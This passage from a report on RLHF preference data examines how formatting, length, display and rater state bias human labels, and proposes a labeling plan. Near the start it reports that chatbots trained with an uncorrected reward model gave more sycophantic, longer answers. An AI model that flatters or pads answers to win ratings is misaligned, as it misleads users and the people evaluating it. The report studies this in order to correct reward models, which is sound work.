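| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B, original reward model | 4.29 | 0.08 | 331 |
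| Qwen3-4B, corrected reward model | 4.53 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward model | 4.02 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, corrected reward model | 4.01 | 0.03 | 291 |

Both chatbots wrote shorter and less sycophantic answers when trained with the corrected reward model than with the original one, and the answers were as good or better. This is stronger evidence than the benchmark gains because it shows how the chatbots behaved after training. But the comparison did not include stated confidence, which rose under the length penalty in the other experiment.

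## Deciding what to standardize

Before a project corrects its reward model or standardizes how answers appear on the screen, it has to decide which presentation effects to keep. Some people who work with preference data argue that style is part of what users value in an answer, while others argue that voters favor looks over facts.

### The dispute over style

In an appendix to the RLHF book, Lambert answers critics who dismiss the method as "just style transfer" by arguing that style and information are intertwined. A new book that retells known material well can become a bestseller, as *Sapiens* did, and a chatbot that is more fun to use gives people something of value even if it provides no new information. Valuing style does not have to mean rewarding length, since Lambert attributes the high arena scores of Meta's Llama 3 models to a more succinct and clever personality than their rivals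 had.

For example, Lambert shows two answers to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" A model trained only on example answers wrote four paragraphs of prose. A related model, also trained on preferences, used numbered lists and bold labels. Lambert considers the information in the two answers similar, but the second also covers inverse reinforcement learning and recommendation systems. Someone who prefers the second answer may do so for that extra material rather than for the lists.

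Lambert concedes that many developers took preference training too far. Alibaba's Qwen team, for example, found that it raised its models' ratings from people but lowered their benchmark scores. Lambert also accepts that longer answers can seem more trustworthy to people who judge them quickly. He cites Starling Beta as a model that handled the trade-off well, because it rose ten places in the arena as its answers grew longer. But a higher arena rank can't show that the extra length helped anyone, since the dispute is about why people vote for the answers they do.

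Surge AI, a company that sells data labeling, takes the opposite view in a post about LMArena. Its best argument is that the arena's voters are unpaid, nothing rewards them for checking facts, and nobody removes those who repeatedly miss invented claims. Developers can therefore climb the ranking by adding length, bold text and emoji, which is easier than making a model more accurate. In one of Surge's examples, a voter chose an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so batter meant for the rectangular pan could overflow the round one.

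Surge also checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them, about the same rate that coin flips between two answers would produce. But many prompts have no single right answer, and the figure does not show that formatting caused the disagreements. Surge has a commercial interest in the conclusion that free votes are worthless.

Existing votes have not settled the dispute. When Zilinskas and colleagues removed the influence of formatting from the Compar:IA ranking, the adjusted ranking agreed no better with benchmarks of ability.

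### A test that could separate the two views

An experiment could test how formatting affects raters by showing them one right and one wrong answer to a question such as the one about cake pans. The software would randomly show both answers plain, both formatted, or only the wrong one formatted, without changing the words. The table gives invented figures for how often raters might choose the right answer.

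| Display | If formatting helps readers judge | If formatting hides errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both plain | 70% | 70% |
| Both formatted | 78% | 62% |
| Only the wrong answer formatted | 72% | 50% |

The second row is the most informative. Its two answers look equally good, so a change from the first row means that formatting has made the error easier or harder to find. The third row measures how many votes a wrong answer can gain from formatting.

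Other raters could read a single answer and then use it to work out, for instance, whether batter for the rectangular pan would fit in the round one. A format that wins votes and also makes these raters faster or more accurate is helping readers. If it only wins votes, the preference for it may be unrelated to comprehension, like the preference for bar graphs in the trial of risk displays.

Neither measure captures enjoyment, which Lambert counts as a real benefit. To measure enjoyment, a project could let people use each style for a week and then ask which they want to keep. The project should also test its common formats separately, because one may help readers while another hides errors.

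### Preferences that raters form on the spot

Both sides assume that raters have preferences that labels can record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often don't. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever came to mind.

They sort responses into four kinds. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers and sometimes scored the same answer more than once.

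| Kind of response | One person's scores for the same answer | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real preference | 10, 50 and 100 for a greeting in reply to "Hello" | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms it on the spot | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
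| Measurement artifact: the task or the reading went wrong | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference, though it may not be fully settled | 63 and 85 for agreeing that no insurrection leader can be a good person | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person's scores for identical answers differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as genuine. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, so they do not show that most ratings reflect non-attitudes.

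In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. The less consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results instead of averaging out. But part of the pattern may have a simpler cause. The harshest raters, who rate nearly everything close to 100, have little room to be inconsistent, so the consistent group will tend to include them. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

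Both datasets contain scores for single items, so they do not show how stable side-by-side choices are. Wu (2026) tested choices more directly in *Aligning to Illusions* by secretly swapping 200 of the preferences that 50 participants had expressed. Participants noticed only 9 percent of the swaps. Some may have forgotten which of two similar texts they had picked, though they should be less likely to forget a strong preference.

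If raters construct a preference while looking at the screen, they have no format-free preference for a correction to recover. The label records what the rater preferred in that display. It is still useful if the chatbot's users will see much the same display, which is a good reason to copy the real product's formatting instead of stripping it from every answer. The possibility that raters construct preferences this way is also a reason to show some pairs twice. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that testing every label would cost too much, and suggest repeating a small subset.

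### The state of the rater

A rater's mood and attention may also change during the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose auditing for this, particularly when raters spend long periods reading distressing material. Suppose a fraction f of labels come from raters under strain, and strain changes the probability of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ. The overall probability then shifts by

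f × δ.

If strain affects 20 percent of labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose one kind of answer in those cases, an even choice becomes 53 to 47 overall. A reward model that fits those labels exactly will score the favored kind of answer ln(0.53 / 0.47), or 0.12, higher. Hiring more raters under the same conditions won't remove the shift.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters will favor answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. This hypothesis is not based on rater data, and most of the evidence that this kind of work causes strain comes from content moderation rather than preference labeling. Their proposed pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of one language model and measure the emotional style of the answers. They acknowledge that the pilot could not show that the raters' state had caused any difference.

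A labeling project can better test the idea because it has its own raters' records. It can log how long each rater has been working, the gap since their last label, how many recent prompts were distressing, and when the instructions changed. It can then check whether raters prefer different kinds of answers as a session goes on, after accounting for topic and model version. Randomizing the order of prompts makes this easier because it keeps hard topics from clustering at the end of the day.

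The same records would show whether raters prefer answers with bold text, or longer answers, more often late in a session than early on. An increase would fit the snack experiments, in which brightness influenced distracted people for longer, but nobody has established this effect in raters.

### Precedents from television tests and WebGPT

Television engineers have had a standard for tests in which people rate picture quality since 1974. The current version is *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. It specifies the room lighting, screen brightness and viewing distance, which for an ordinary high-definition picture is 3.2 times the picture's height. The ITU's recommendations for sound tests also set listening conditions.

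The standard describes two viewing environments. A dark laboratory makes faults easy to see, and a brighter room imitates a home. Testers using consumer televisions must switch off the set's own image processing unless they are testing that processing. They also report the make, model and size of the screen, because there is some evidence that size affects the results.

Sessions last at most half an hour and begin with about five practice presentations whose scores do not count. The presentations appear in random order, and testers can repeat some pictures to check whether observers are consistent.

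Most of this also applies to AI answers. A project can choose between a display that makes differences easy to see and one that matches the product, turn off software that alters the answers, keep sessions short, and discard the first few labels. Room lighting and viewing distance matter much less for text. The standard's usual minimum of 15 observers doesn't apply, because the number needed depends on the size of the effect and on how much raters differ. A chatbot's answer also has no perfect version to compare it with, while a picture test can start from an undamaged original.

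The ITU's older standard assumed cathode-ray tubes, so it set out new conditions for flat panels in *General viewing conditions for subjective assessment of quality of SDTV and HDTV* (2012). A chat interface can change every week, so each label should include the version of the interface the rater saw. The ITU notes that laboratories can get systematically different results even when they follow the same standard, possibly because their observers differ in skill. A project that changes its labeling vendor should therefore expect its labels to change somewhat, even if the interface stays the same.

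If only one side of a comparison has a conspicuous feature, raters may be able to tell which answer came from the model. In *WebGPT*, an early OpenAI experiment, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model to search the web and answer questions with references, then compared its answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. The Reddit answers rarely had citations, so the researchers removed the model's citations to keep raters from identifying its answers. They also hired new contractors who had not seen their detailed criteria, and gave them only brief instructions. These raters preferred the model's answers 69 percent of the time.

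Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that even with citations removed, the model's writing style still differed from Reddit's, and that raters found facts harder to check without references. They put more weight on a comparison with answers that people had written using the same browsing tool, in which both sides kept their references. The model won 56 percent of the time. The opponents were different, so the gap between 69 and 56 percent does not measure the effect of citations. But the experiment suggests hiding a feature when it mainly reveals the source, and showing it on both sides when raters need it to judge the answer.

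### Choosing a treatment for each setting

A project can fix each setting for everyone, randomize it, record it and adjust for it in the analysis, or leave it free. The table assumes a general chatbot whose users see rendered Markdown.

| Setting | Treatment | Reason | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renderer | Fix, to match the product | A display fault can look like a bad answer | The faults are easy to demonstrate, but their effect on votes is uncertain |
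| Font and width | Fix | They change how easy an answer is to read and how much fits on the screen | Weak for AI answers; a font changed essay scores in one small experiment |
| Formulas and code | Fix: support every common notation and use one environment to run code | Raters may blame the model for a failure of the interface | Weak on size, but the risk is clear |
| Position | Randomize, then adjust | Some raters never properly compare the second answer | Strong, though the effect varies greatly between interfaces |
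| Streaming | Fix: show both finished answers together | Timing can influence judgments of identical text | Moderate, from experiments |
| Length | Record and adjust, and report both results | Extra words may be padding or useful facts | Strong that length and votes are related; weak on how much is bias |
| Format | Leave free, but remove it in a random sample | It may help users, and they will see it | Moderate for lists, weak for bold |
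| Citations | Fix: show on both sides if users need them, otherwise hide | People rarely open them but trust answers that have them | Moderate for trust, weaker for votes |
| Model names | Fix: hide until after the vote | A name can replace judgment of the answer | Weak for people, but hiding names costs almost nothing |
| Device | Record and adjust | Phones show less text, and their users may differ | Weak |

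Some of these choices depend on the product. A voice assistant's raters, for example, should listen to the answers. A project studying delay should randomize it instead of removing it.

Because adjusting for length can also remove credit for real quality, a project should report results both with and without the adjustment.

### A plan for 10,000 comparisons

Suppose a company can afford 10,000 labels for its chatbot. It could collect 9,000 ordinary labels and use the other 1,000 to check them.

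| Labels | Number | Display | Rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main set | 9,000 pairs | Standard | One rater for each pair |
| Repeats | 500 of those pairs | Standard, with the sides swapped | The same rater, at least a week later |
| Plain versions | The same 500 pairs | Formatting removed, same sides | A different rater |

In each of the 500 pairs, one answer should have more formatting than the other. Neither should contain tables, code or formulas, which might be unreadable without formatting. In 200 of the pairs, the question should have a known correct answer, which only one of the pair gives. A script removes the bold and heading marks and turns list items into ordinary sentences, and someone checks that the words are otherwise unchanged. The result will apply to pairs like these, not to all 9,000 pairs.

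For every label, the company stores the raw output, the display version, the window size, which side each answer was on, when the answers appeared, and when the rater chose. It also keeps an image of the rendered page for a sample of pairs. If the display has to change during the project, raters relabel some earlier pairs in the new version before the company combines the two sets. Lambert describes contracts in which vendors deliver labels in weekly batches and the first weeks are partly for calibration. The company should spread the check labels across all the batches, so that a change in the raters or instructions doesn't look like an effect of formatting.

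Repeated comparisons show where preferences are unstable. Raters might repeat their choice on 88 percent of factual questions but only 60 percent of requests for emotional advice. Random guessing between two answers would give 50 percent. The company could then ask raters a more specific question about the advice or assign more raters to each pair. It should not simply drop the inconsistent raters, because their opinions may differ from everyone else's.

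To measure the effect of formatting, the company scores each verdict as 1 if the more formatted answer wins, 0 if it loses and ½ for a tie. The effect is the average score in the original display minus the average for the same pairs without formatting. If a fifth of verdicts are ties and the rest split evenly, one verdict has a variance of 0.2. If two raters' verdicts on the same pair have a correlation of 0.25, the standard error of the effect is

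√(2 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.25) / 500) = 0.0245.

With 500 pairs, the 95 percent interval extends about 5 points either side of the estimate, or further if a few raters do most of the rating. An estimate within 3 points of zero would rule out an effect larger than about 8 points. To rule out an effect larger than 5 points with such an estimate, the company would need to test about 2,900 pairs.

It also compares how often the right answer wins, with and without formatting, in the 200 pairs that have one. This estimate is accurate to about 7 points either way. The company writes down its rule before it sees any results:

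| Right answers, with formatting | Effect of formatting on votes | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Win at least 7 points less often | Any size | Treat formatting as a bias and correct the reward model |
| Win at least 7 points more often | Any size | Keep the formatting and the labels |
| No clear change | Under 3 points | Leave the labels alone |
| No clear change | 3 to 5 points | Test more pairs |
| No clear change | Over 5 points | Keep the labels, report results with and without an adjustment for format, and check more right and wrong answers |

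Suppose the more formatted answers score 57 percent in the original display and 50 percent without formatting. Formatting has then changed the votes by 7 points (interval roughly 2 to 12). Right answers win 71 percent of the time with formatting and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The last row applies, so the company should not yet train its reward model to ignore formatting. Labeling another 600 pairs with one right and one wrong answer would take 1,200 more labels and cut the uncertainty about whether formatting hides errors from about 7 points to 3.5.
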